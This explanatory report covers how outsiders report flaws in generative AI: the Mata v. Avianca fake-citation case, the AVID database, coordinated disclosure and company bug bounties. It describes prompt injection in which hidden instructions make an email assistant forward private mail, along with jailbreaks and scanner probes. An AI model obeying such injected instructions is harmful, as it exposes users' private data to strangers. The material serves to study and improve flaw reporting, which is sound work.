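# Nonprofit AI flaw alliances and community reporting of flaws in generative AI

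## What counts as an AI flaw, and who handles reports of one?

AI flaw reporting is the practice of documenting faulty or harmful behaviour in an AI system and telling someone who can act on it. Those who report flaws from outside the companies include academic researchers, security testers and ordinary users. Their methods come largely from software security, where outsiders have reported dangerous bugs to manufacturers for about thirty years. Nonprofit groups that support this work include the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), which keeps a public record of AI failures called the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID). *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a shared reporting form, argues that companies cannot find every critical flaw through their own testing, particularly once people use a system in settings its makers never considered. Flaw reporting also takes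 terms from software security, but some of the best-known failures of generative AI do not fit them.

### The invented court cases

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because it was filed too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used OpenAI's ChatGPT to research the reply. The reply, which his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed on 1 March 2023, cited court decisions that did not exist. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered copies, and LoDuca submitted excerpts of the fake decisions. In his June 2023 sanctions order, *Mata v. Avianca*, Castel described the legal analysis in one of the decisions as "gibberish". That decision's docket number belonged to an unrelated case.

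Castel listed the harms of citing fake cases: the other side spends time and money exposing them, the court loses time it needs for other cases, the client may go without arguments based on real precedent, and judges find their names on opinions they never wrote. The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 and write to each of those judges, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. They were sanctioned for bad faith, chiefly because the lawyers stood by the fake decisions after the court questioned them. Schwartz explained the original mistake by testifying that he had believed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own".

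The case is now *Incident 541* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI. A similar case followed within months and is recorded in the database as *Incident 623*. Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, gave his own attorney citations that Google's chatbot Bard had made up, and the attorney put them in a court motion. The judge in that case found no evidence of bad faith and imposed no sanctions, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Michael Cohen Submits AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations in Court Filing* (2024).

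Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a worldwide count of court decisions about material invented by AI. The count was an estimated 712 in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 eleven months later (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most involve people representing themselves. The quarterly figure fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and doesn't consider the problem a major one. His count includes only the fakes that a court noticed and wrote about, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots invent cases.

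*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024), an account of a public test of a language model, discusses the two incidents involving ChatGPT and Bard because nobody attacked either system. Lawyers, clients and courts were still harmed, and it is unclear whether the harm was the expected result of a known failure rate or came from a deeper problem that somebody should have identified and disclosed.

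### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

In software security, a reportable problem is usually called a *vulnerability*. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which keeps the standard list of publicly known ones, defines it as a problem that results from an exploitable weakness and that damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means an attacker can read secret data, alter data without permission, or stop a system from working. Schwartz did none of these things. ChatGPT leaked nothing and kept working as before, so a security team that received his story as a vulnerability report would have had good grounds to close it.

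*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) therefore proposed a wider term, *flaw*. A flaw is a behaviour or condition of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied policy on its safety, security or proper use, whether or not anyone has been harmed. This wording is closer to Longpre and colleagues' than to the 2024 original, a difference that matters below. A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a breach of policy.

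| Example | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An image generator that promises pictures free of demographic bias draws nearly every surgeon as a man | Flaw | The behaviour breaks a stated policy, with no attacker and no known victim |
| An email assistant obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in a message, and can forward private mail | Vulnerability | The stranger can exploit the weakness to breach confidentiality |
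| A law firm lets its staff paste chatbot research into court papers unchecked | Hazard | The conditions for harm exist, but no harm has followed yet |
| Mata's lawyers file invented decisions | Incident | The event took place and did damage |

The labels overlap. The email assistant's weakness is also a flaw, and if someone uses it to steal mail, the theft is an incident. Writers also define the terms differently. Longpre and colleagues give "hazard" and "vulnerability" identical definitions, except that safety engineers use the first word and security professionals the second. The narrower security sense of "vulnerability" is more useful for sorting reports, because publishing a problem early carries a risk when an attacker could exploit it, and that risk does not arise with a biased image generator.

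### Two published definitions

Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour that falls outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". Intent covers the purpose and performance the developer has stated. Scope covers the limits of intended operation, including weaknesses the developer admits and does not plan to fix. Both belong in the model card, a document that describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy concerning safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system.

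The two definitions give opposite answers in some cases of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user. One of Cattell and colleagues' sample scope statements, for a language model with no protections, lists prompt injection as out of scope. Suppose a small company builds an email assistant on that model, and a stranger's message causes the assistant to forward a customer's private mail. This isn't a flaw under the model's card, because the developer excluded prompt injection in advance, but it is a flaw under the policy definition, because an email assistant has an obvious if unwritten rule against sending private mail to strangers. Cattell and colleagues would narrow the gap by requiring a card for the whole system, which would force the assistant's maker to take a position on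 prompt injection, but the conflict remains if the maker doesn't publish one.

If flaws are tied to documentation, the reporter and the developer can both look up the standard, but a developer can reduce the number of reportable flaws by writing less. Cattell and colleagues judged the card for one base model, from the French company Mistral, too sparse to support their own process, and McGregor and colleagues observe that nobody can show a violation of intent that was never stated. The policy definition doesn't depend on documentation, but it doesn't specify who decides which unwritten policies apply to a system. Longpre and colleagues concede that any definition of reportable flaws involves normative choices that others may dispute.

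The invented citations are easier to classify as a flaw under the policy definition, because nearly everyone would agree that a tool that offers legal research should not make up its sources. Under the intent-and-scope definition, the answer depends on what OpenAI had published about ChatGPT's accuracy by early 2023, and a sufficiently broad disclaimer would mean that the citations did not count as a flaw.

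### How software security handles a report

People working on AI flaw reporting are trying to adapt *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (CVD), in which the maker hears of a problem first and the public hears after the maker has had time to fix it. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* describes the process as gathering information from those who find vulnerabilities, coordinating its exchange among the parties concerned, and disclosing the vulnerabilities and their remedies.

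A typical case starts with a private report to the maker. The maker tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is and prepares a fix, while the reporter says nothing publicly. Once the fix is ready, or an agreed period has run out, one or both of them publish the vulnerability along with the fix. Users and administrators then install the fix, which CERT/CC treats as a separate phase. Their machines remain vulnerable until they install it.

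The silence protects users, who could otherwise be attacked before a fix exists. The prospect of publication puts pressure on the maker, and Longpre and colleagues cite research finding that disclosure led companies to release patches much faster. One group of AI researchers followed the same routine when it found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, telling OpenAI privately and waiting the customary 90 days before publishing. Cattell and colleagues hold up this episode as a model. They add that in ordinary software disclosure, if a maker refuses to acknowledge a problem, the reporter's only recourse is to argue the case publicly.

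Three institutions keep this system running:

- The **CVE list**, which dates from 1999, gives each publicly known vulnerability its own identifier, so that everyone who discusses a bug can be sure it is the same bug. The MITRE Corporation, a US nonprofit, manages the list. It authorises other organisations to issue identifiers for their own areas and handles disputes that they cannot settle.
- The **Common Vulnerability Scoring System** (CVSS) turns the severity of a vulnerability into a number. An administrator with hundreds of open vulnerabilities can use the scores to decide which to patch first.
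- The **CERT Coordination Center** (CERT/CC), at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, has acted as a go-between since 1988. Its help matters most where one weakness affects the products of several makers, who must all prepare fixes before anyone publishes.

Machine learning has fit awkwardly into these arrangements. In a 2021 slide deck, *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, staff at the Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent body, asked what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE identifiers. Three years later, Cattell and colleagues named only two CVE entries for machine-learning systems, one of them for an email filter that attackers could imitate to learn how to evade it. Researchers who found a way past the security firm Cylance's machine-learning malware detector got a public notice from CERT/CC but no CVE entry. By July 2026, CERT/CC had begun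 connecting its case-handling platform to the FLARE-AI form. Its experts and an AI incident team from the Software Engineering Institute review the reports that arrive this way and, when warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*.

### Where AI strains the practice

**Developers and users expect models to make mistakes,** so one bad output may not prove a flaw in the way that one demonstration can prove a software bug. Cattell and colleagues use a spam filter as an example. A report that it let one unwanted message through is nearly worthless, and even thousands of such messages may only call for an update to the training data. A report of a simple way to get any message past the filter is very valuable. One example is also enough when a developer cannot tolerate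 an output even once. Between these extremes, a reporter has to show a pattern by collecting many outputs and sampling them fairly.

Invented citations fall into that middle ground. A news item from early 2024, which the AI Incident Database files under the Cohen case, cites a study in which language models gave false answers to legal queries 69 to 88 percent of the time. Those models are now well out of date, but at that error rate a developer would have learned nothing new from one more fake court decision. Schwartz, however, was unaware of the problem. If his case involved a reportable flaw, it may have been the gap between what specialists knew about the error rate and what an ordinary user understood.

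**Hosted models change without notice.** Most people reach a commercial model through a website or a programming interface, on computers that the developer controls, and they usually cannot see which version they are using. A developer can alter the model overnight, leaving someone reporting a flaw unable to reproduce it or prove that it existed. Cattell and colleagues note that CVE entries for hosted services of any kind are rare. Developers consulted by Longpre and colleagues said that they need to know the model, the version, how the user reached it and the user's location, whereas most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

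**A fix may mean retraining.** Fixing a conventional bug usually means changing code. Fixing a model may require new training, a different architecture or a narrower statement of what the product is for. Developers can also leave the model as it is and add a second one to block, for example, hateful text. This improves the system, but the flaw remains for anyone who uses the original model on its own. Cattell and colleagues warn that a problem solved in one version can return in the next, and want accepted reports re-tested periodically. Coordinated disclosure gives developers time to fix a flaw before it is made public, but that period is hard to set when nobody can say in advance what the fix will be or recognise when it is complete.

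### Who does what

CERT/CC distinguishes the finder of a vulnerability from the reporter who notifies the maker, but they are often the same person, and in AI "reporter" generally covers both. The *developer* makes the system and can change it. The *deployer* uses it. The AI Incident Database's entry for Incident 541 lists OpenAI as the alleged developer and the lawyers Schwartz and LoDuca as deployers, and also lists both lawyers among those harmed. A *coordinator* passes reports between reporters and the organisations affected. A *database* keeps a public record that others can learn from, but its editors have no power over the system that failed. One organisation may fill several of these roles. CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* records that CERT/CC has at different times filled all five roles in its own scheme.

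In the Mata case, Avianca's lawyers reported the problem to the court, which had authority over the lawyers in the case but not over OpenAI. The database entry came from 58 press reports. Someone who wanted to report the same behaviour directly would first have to decide what to call it, because reporting channels accept different kinds of flaws. In Longpre and colleagues' survey of 12 channels, CERT/CC and the security programmes of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI list vulnerabilities as their scope. OpenAI has a separate form for safety incidents in its own products, and the AI Incident Database accepts hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents from any system.

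## What does a nonprofit flaw alliance do?

A flaw alliance helps people outside AI companies find, record and report flaws in AI systems, but it has no power to change those systems. ARVA's main product is its database, AVID. It also gives away software for testing and record-keeping, helps run workshops and public tests, and argues for policies that protect outside testers. People wrote the first AVID reports by hand, but by March 2026 nearly all of the database came from automated tests and imports from other collections.

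### Origins and activities

According to AVID's review of its first year, a small group built the website, compiled the first entries and drew up a scheme for classifying failures during the 2022 holiday season. The database went live in January 2023, within about two months of ChatGPT's release. ARVA, the organisation that runs AVID, became a recognised US nonprofit that April.

The Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (AVAR)* (2025) quotes ARVA's mission as helping communities "recognize, diagnose, and manage vulnerabilities" in the AI that affects them. In *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*, Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues use the term "harmful flaws" instead. This is the better description because much of what ARVA records involves no attacker. They argue that communities can't do this work unless journalists, researchers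 and civil society groups are free to examine AI systems from outside.

In its first year, ARVA helped people recognise, diagnose and manage AI flaws. For recognition, it organised a public red-teaming event in August 2023 with AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists. For diagnosis, it released Biasaware, a free tool that checks datasets for bias. For management, it released avidtools, a software package described in AVID's *Python SDK*. A development team can use avidtools to turn its test results into AVID-style records and build an in-house database of known problems. The package is of little use to anyone who doesn't write code, so people without technical training mostly encounter ARVA through its events and its reporting form.

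Much of the remaining work concerns policy. In 2023 ARVA answered a US government request for comments on AI accountability and published a brief on red-teaming with the research institute Data & Society. ARVA officer Borhane Blili-Hamelin works on standards for finding and disclosing harmful flaws, according to Data & Society's *Borhane Blili-Hamelin*, and helped write the open letter on protecting good-faith testers. NIST (2024), the US standards agency, named ARVA among the first members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium. Membership is weak evidence of influence, since the same list included Amazon, Anthropic and Bank of America.

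The review of 2023 lists events, grants, publications and software releases. It doesn't include the number of flaws that communities found or the number that developers fixed, which would better measure progress on the mission.

### How AVID organises failures

AVID has two layers. A *report* describes one occurrence of a failure, with evidence. A *vulnerability* describes a recurring failure, supported by the reports beneath it. AVID co-founder Subho Majumdar compared the vulnerability layer to CVE entries in the launch announcement, *Introducing AVID v0.1*.

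*AVID-2022-V001* (Saini and Luccioni, 2022), one of the first entries, records gender bias in bert-base-uncased, an early language model from Google. Two reports support the entry. One covers bias in how the model completed sentences, measured with a metric called HONEST. The other covers a test of whether the model linked professions to gender stereotypes, using a dataset called WinoBias. A team considering the model can read the vulnerability entry to learn about the general problem and the reports to see how someone measured it.

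AVID uses "vulnerability" much more broadly than the security field does. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the term covers both weaknesses that attackers can exploit and unintentional failures, such as biased datasets, poor data and models that react too strongly to small changes in their input. This is close to what the 2024 disclosure proposal calls a flaw. The 13 vulnerabilities at launch included a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona and Microsoft's Tay chatbot. The method of getting past Cylance's malware detector had never received a CVE entry, but AVID later gave it an identifier.

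AVID's *Base Classes* sorts reports into four types, from the least quantitative evidence to the most:

1. An *issue* is a qualitative judgement based on one example or a handful.
2. An *advisory* is a qualitative judgement based on several incidents.
3. A *measurement* is a quantitative test with data and a metric.
4. A *detection* is a measurement that crosses a threshold or passes a statistical test, so that someone has judged the result critical.

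The ranking suits models, whose behaviour varies from one answer to the next, better than ordinary software bugs. AVID files imported CVE entries as advisories, which rank below measurements, even when a single demonstration has proved that the bug exists. A report's type is therefore a poor guide to how serious a problem is or how certain anyone is about it.

Reports and vulnerabilities also carry labels from AVID's own taxonomy, which has two views. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* describes the *effect view* as a tool for auditors, who want to know what kinds of risk a system poses. It divides failures into security, ethics and performance, and then into numbered categories and subcategories. The *lifecycle view* is for developers, who want to know where in their work a problem can arise. It has six stages, adapted from a standard process for data projects:

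- business understanding
- data understanding
- data preparation
- model development
- evaluation
- deployment

Each failure appears in both views. Saini and Luccioni's entry, for example, is listed under ethics, in the group fairness subcategory, and under the evaluation stage. An auditor reviewing a hiring tool could look up group fairness and find the BERT measurements. A developer could look up the evaluation stage to see what to test for before release.

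The boundaries between the three domains are not always clear. AVID classifies a report that ChatGPT invented academic papers as an ethics problem ("generative misinformation"), but it classifies a later test for false claims by another model as a performance problem ("accuracy"). Someone who searched only one of these domains would miss part of the evidence about models stating falsehoods.

### A record, field by field

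*AVID-2023-R0002* (Borkar, 2023), the report about invented papers, describes the same behaviour that misled Roberto Mata's lawyers. Borkar submitted it on 5 January 2023, eight weeks before the lawyers filed the invented court decisions.

The identifier gives the year and marks the entry as a report, with an R where a vulnerability would have a V. The *description* reads "ChatGPT links wrong authors to papers". Under *details*, Borkar explains that he asked ChatGPT to recommend papers on explainability, privacy and attacks on machine learning. ChatGPT gave the wrong authors for papers, some of which did not exist. It credited *Explaining Explanations*, a survey by Gilpin and colleagues, to Zach Lipton, who had no part in it. Borkar also included a prompt for reproducing the result: "Can you recommend any papers on explainability?"

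The classification follows a field for references. The risk domain is ethics and the subcategory is E0402, generative misinformation. The lifecycle stages are evaluation and deployment, so a developer could look for the problem while testing the model and again once the public was using it.

The next group of fields identifies what failed. OpenAI appears as both *developer* and *deployer* because it made ChatGPT and ran the service. The *artifact*, AVID's word for the thing affected, is a system named ChatGPT. The remaining fields give the report type (issue), the credit to Borkar, the date and a version number.

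Borkar described the problem clearly enough for a stranger to understand it and try it, but the entry leaves out which version of ChatGPT he used, how many answers he collected, and how many were wrong. OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT many times since then, so nobody can use the prompt to check his result. The entry also has no field for whether anyone told OpenAI or what the company did. Other entries have more basic gaps. The record on BERT has a blank developer field and lists Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, as the deployer, so a reader who wanted the model changed would have to find out elsewhere that Google made it.

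Even a perfect AVID record would probably not have helped Mata's lawyers, because AVID is intended for data scientists, machine-learning engineers and auditors, and a lawyer trying out a chatbot had no reason to look there. A warning inside ChatGPT would have had a better chance of reaching them, but only OpenAI could add one.

### The 2026 rebuild

AVID started with 13 vulnerabilities and five reports. Majumdar promised that it would expand quickly, but it grew slowly. Only 33 reports have numbers from before 2026, and none has a number from 2024. A rebuild then added 277 reports at once, which Majumdar announced in an undated post, *What's New in AVID*. The new material apparently includes records from early March 2026, so the release probably came that month or soon after.

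The rebuild also narrowed AVID's scope. The old database covered any machine-learning system, but new entries must concern general-purpose AI, meaning systems that people can put to many different uses. Majumdar lists four kinds:

- generative models whose weights anyone can download
- closed systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the programming interfaces behind them
- tools and code libraries for building general-purpose AI
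- finished applications and agents, including groups of agents that work together

AVID keeps its older entries, with a note that it selected them under broader rules. They include the Uber crash, robotic surgery malfunctions and a scheduling algorithm that allegedly caused financial problems for Starbucks workers. A similar new case might no longer qualify, even if the harm were just as serious, because these systems have narrow purposes.

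Majumdar says the scope changed because many serious failures now arise in the software around a model. One of his examples is a bug in DB-GPT, a tool for working with databases through a language model. This path traversal bug lets an attacker reach files outside the folder the program is supposed to use. Another bug lets hidden instructions run an attacker's code through a plug-in for GPT Academic, a research assistant. A developer who tested only the underlying language model would find neither. Both bugs already have CVE numbers, so AVID's copies mainly place them in a collection of AI problems rather than add new information.

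AVID now accepts new submissions only as reports, not as vulnerabilities. Majumdar explains that the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, and that AVID wants to work with other organisations on a standard definition. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) support this view in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a study from the research organisation RAND. They call for clear standards on how to classify AI-specific weaknesses and fit them into existing systems for managing vulnerabilities.

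The pause had a limited effect, since no vulnerability entry has a number later than 2023. But it leaves AVID without a way to connect related reports under a shared entry. For example, the database holds six reports of the same test, each for a different model, in which a scanner sends instructions in Morse code. If several of those models failed, AVID would have recorded the pattern in a vulnerability entry. For now, readers have to find and compare the reports themselves.

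AVID's founders originally mapped every record to the security, ethics and performance scheme. That scheme is now one of several taxonomies in a library, which AVID stores in MISP format, a standard that security teams use to exchange threat information. Readers can also sort records by CVSS severity scores or by the attack techniques in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and an organisation can add its own scheme. Majumdar argues that security staff, policy staff and engineers think in different categories but can use the same evidence. Offering several taxonomies avoids disputes over which one is right, but somebody still has to assign each record to the right place in each scheme.

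The avidtools package can convert the output of other testing programs into AVID records. One such program is garak, a free scanner for language models. A garak *probe* sends a model a batch of prompts designed to cause a particular kind of failure, and a *detector* then checks the answers for that failure. AVID creates one report for each combination of probe and model, so scanning a single model can produce 88 reports.

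Dora and Majumdar, in *AVID Announces Integration with Giskard Scan*, describe a similar arrangement for Giskard, another free testing tool. The user runs a scan and exports the results in AVID's format with one more line of code. Giskard assigns the AVID categories automatically. The user can submit the reports or keep them private. Other parts of avidtools, called connectors, fetch CVE entries by number and import case studies from MITRE ATLAS. AVID's older documentation uses the corruption of the Tay chatbot and the email-filter weakness in Proofpoint's software as examples.

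**Drafting a report from a web address.** The newest connector takes a link to a page about a failure, and an AI agent reads the page and fills in AVID's fields. Majumdar says nearly all early contributors to the vulnerability collection had trouble with the long form. The connector could save people a good deal of time, particularly when a researcher has already published a detailed account. Contributors should still check the draft against the page, since language models can get names and sources wrong, as Borkar found.

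### Who supplies the entries?

AVID's *Database* lists 740 reports and 40 vulnerabilities. The newest reports date from 17 March 2026. Majumdar had promised a release every one or two weeks, so either the schedule lapsed or later releases are missing from the list.

The list doesn't state how each report arrived, but the titles usually make it clear enough for a rough count:

| Apparent origin | Reports | Share |
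|---|---:|---:|
| Automated scans and benchmark tests | 541 | 73% |
| Imported CVE entries | 92 | 12% |
| Jailbreaks from 0DIN, a bug bounty for generative AI | 66 | 9% |
| Disclosures from security and software companies | 31 | 4% |
| Other reports | 10 | 1% |

On the strictest count, about one report in a hundred might come from an individual community member. The ten "other" reports are Borkar's, two more about ChatGPT from 2023, two from 2025 and the five bias measurements from AVID's launch. Some of those ten came from people close to AVID, so the share from outsiders could be lower.

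The community share rises to about 6 percent if it includes the disclosures from Wiz, The Browser Company and Mindgard, which Majumdar describes as "crowdsourced". It reaches about 14 percent if it also includes the 66 reports from 0DIN, which pays outside researchers to find *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. However, those researchers reported to a company's bounty programme, and AVID obtained their findings afterwards.

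The 277 reports in the rebuild appear to be the 92 CVE entries, the 66 jailbreaks, the 31 company disclosures and 88 garak tests of one model, Kimi-K2 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which add up to exactly 277. The other 430 reports numbered 2026 are all automated tests of other models, so all of AVID's growth since the announcement has come from automated tests.

The number of reports also overstates the number of failures. In one garak test for toxic language, AVID (2026) lists 23 passes out of 25 for Kimi-K2, so the model failed twice. In another test, for false claims, AVID (2026) lists 100 passes out of 100. If the column heading is right, the model passed every time, so the entry doesn't meet AVID's own definition of a report as an occurrence of a failure. The result could still help someone choose between models. Neither entry credits anyone with running the test.

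None of the 541 automated results is labeled a "detection", so AVID has not marked any of them as bad enough to matter. The only five detections in the database date from 2022. Readers have to decide for themselves whether two toxic answers out of 25 is a serious problem. Bulk imports also bring in some odd material, such as a CVE entry about a weakness in Microsoft accounts that has no obvious connection with AI.

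Automation produces complete, consistent records and lets readers compare six models on the same probes, which scattered personal reports can't do. The old approach depended on people filling in a long form, and very few did. But a scanner tests only for problems its developers have thought of, so a collection made up mainly of scans will contain few of the unforeseen failures that outside reporting is supposed to catch. AVID is now more useful as a tool for engineers choosing or testing models than as a record of what affected communities have found.

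### Other nonprofit groups

ARVA is one of several nonprofit groups that work on AI failures. Some keep records and others organise tests:

| Group | What it collects or runs | Who may contribute |
|---|---|---|
| ARVA | AVID, a technical database of failures in general-purpose AI, along with tools and workshops | Anyone, through a form or the project's GitHub page |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents involving AI, linked to published accounts of them | Anyone, through a public form; editors prepare the entries |
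| AIAAIC | A repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation | Anyone may suggest a case |
| AI Village | Talks, contests and public tests, mainly at the DEF CON security conference | Chiefly people who attend the events |
| Humane Intelligence | Red-teaming exercises and bounties for finding bias | Participants in each exercise or contest |

AVID and the AI Incident Database overlap the most, and both have entries on ChatGPT's invented references. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 464* dates the problem to 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. It lists OpenAI as the alleged developer and deployer and ChatGPT's users as the people harmed. The entry briefly describes how ChatGPT produced convincing citations and links to things that did not exist, and refers readers to several separate accounts. Borkar's entry in AVID is based on one person's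 experience, but it includes a prompt and a technical classification.

The AI Incident Database is the better starting point for a journalist or regulator who wants to know whether a failure has affected people, while AVID is better for an engineer who wants to test for it, at least when the record includes enough detail to repeat the test. AVID draws the same distinction in its FAQ and promises reproducible information about particular models and datasets. MITRE ATLAS covers deliberate attacks and leaves out failures that happen without an attacker.

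Contributing to the AI Incident Database also takes less work. A person who has read about a chatbot's mistake can submit a link to the story, whereas someone writing a good AVID report has to identify the system, describe the failure and ideally measure it. That may be one reason AVID has had to rely so heavily on imports. AIAAIC accepts an even wider range of material, because a controversy about an algorithm can qualify without proof of a technical fault.

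AI Village and Humane Intelligence work at an earlier stage. They bring people together to look for failures, often in systems the participants would not otherwise have tested in an organised way. Their events can produce many examples quickly, but a finding may reach only the organisers and the companies involved unless someone also adds it to a lasting public record. ARVA does both kinds of work, and the groups share people and projects. Brian Pendleton, a founding director of ARVA, also leads community efforts at AI Village.

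## How does this differ from company-run red-teaming?

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. AI companies do it with their own staff and with outsiders they hire or reward, and community groups such as AI Village and Humane Intelligence also organise it. In both cases, testers often type prompts into a model and look for bad answers. Company and community red-teaming differ in who controls the work, and this affects which flaws testers find and what happens after they find them.

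### Who controls the testing

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) lists the choices that red-teaming organisers have to make, such as who leads the exercise, how much access testers get and how much the public learns. The table below compares three common arrangements on similar questions.

| | Company's own team | Outsiders whom the company hires or pays | Independent community testing |
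|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the target? | The company | The company, through a contract or a list of eligible flaws | The testers or the organisers of an event |
| What access do testers get? | Potentially everything, including training data and versions without safeguards | Usually the public product or programming interface, sometimes an unreleased version | Usually only what any customer can use |
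| Who judges the result? | The company | The company | The testers or organisers, although the company makes its own judgement before acting |
| Who owns the findings? | The company | The company usually gains broad rights to use them | The testers or organisers, unless they have agreed otherwise |
| What reaches the public? | Whatever the company chooses | Whatever the company permits | Whatever the testers choose, at some legal risk |
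| Who can order a fix? | The company's managers | The company's managers | The company's managers |

Some exercises combine features of company-run red-teaming and community reporting. At the DEF CON security conference in August 2023, for example, members of the public did the testing, but the organisers gave them 21 categories of harm to look for.

No matter who finds a flaw, only the company can change a model it hosts. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), other people can modify their own copies but not everyone else's.

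### The case for testing in-house

A company's own testers can examine parts of a system that outsiders rarely see, such as its training data, its internal design and the model before the company added safeguards. This access can lead them directly to the cause of a flaw. Singh and colleagues describe a Google DeepMind project in which one language model wrote test prompts for another. The researchers found that a single offensive joke appeared hundreds of times in the tested model's training data and recommended removing it before any further training. An outsider who got the model to tell the joke could not have traced it to the data.

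Companies can also test for longer. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises, which tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the models at DEF CON. Two of these exercises lasted six or seven months before release. Crowd testers, by contrast, spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. With so little time, they tended to return to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so harder problems may have gone untested. The longer exercises relied on subject experts, some from outside the companies, so this advantage comes from a company's resources and doesn't require the testers to be employees.

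Testing before release matters most when a company plans to publish a model's weights. An academic expert on AI governance told Singh and colleagues that once people have copied the model, a developer cannot take back a dangerous ability, even by removing the original download. If the model is hosted, the developer can still intervene after launch.

A team testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may end up with instructions too dangerous to publish, and a company can limit how many people see them. Anthropic kept the details of its national security testing private for this reason, according to Feffer and colleagues.

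Employees can also act on what they find by changing the training data, the training objective or the filters around the model. However, an industry practitioner who trains models told Singh and colleagues that she could change a model's data but had no say over how customers adapted or used it. Her team ran a full red-teaming exercise only for major releases, because testing every small variation would cost too much and slow the work down. Where other companies do the same, insiders also give less attention to the unannounced changes that make hosted models hard for outsiders to study.

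The main argument against relying on in-house teams is that they may have a conflict of interest. Feffer and colleagues argue that, as a result, an internal team may never recommend a drastic step such as blocking a release. Outsiders might recommend it but usually have no power to enforce it. All six exercises they studied revealed problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. This is weaker evidence of a conflict of interest than it seems, because the researchers found their cases through public reports and news stories, and would probably have missed any model that a company withheld without announcing it.

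### What companies pay outsiders to find

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports. These programmes concentrate on security problems and a narrow class of dangerous jailbreaks.

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public safety bounty for risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI also took applications from vetted testers between April and June for a separate contest, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). Anthropic has a public security bounty, with rules in a policy dated May 2026, and a second programme for approved applicants, described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Google started a dedicated AI bounty programme in October 2025, covered by SecurityWeek and by Infosecurity Magazine's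 *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Microsoft pays for reports of flaws in its Copilot assistants.

| Programme | Pays for | Excludes | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account bans | Jailbreaks, and breaches of content rules with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact | Up to $7,500 |
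| OpenAI, biological | One prompt that gets a model to answer five biological safety questions | Everything else | $25,000 for the first complete success |
| Anthropic, security | Flaws in code and infrastructure | Jailbreaks, harmful content and invented facts | Varies; $100 where the report leads only to a warning in the documentation |
| Anthropic, model safety | New jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats across many questions | Technical flaws in the company's systems | Up to $35,000 |
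| Google | Harmful actions by AI products, theft of data or models, help with phishing | Prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Security flaws, including ways to infer what was in the training data | Flaws that are already public, and those of low severity | $250 to $8,000 for inferring hidden information |

A person who reported invented court decisions like those in the Mata case would probably earn nothing today. Anthropic excludes "hallucinations", the usual term for a model's false statements, from its security bounty, although it invites people to email it about safety problems. Google encourages reports about harmful content but doesn't think a reward programme is the right way to handle them, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI may pay for other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific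 remedy. The invented decisions harmed users, but OpenAI had no single correction that would have stopped its model from making things up.

Another obstacle to reporting common flaws is that companies don't pay for reports of flaws they already know about. Google (2023) applied this rule to its AI products from an early stage, and also refused to pay for reports of potentially harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible. Both rules make sense for a company buying new information, but they make payment less likely for flaws that affect more people.

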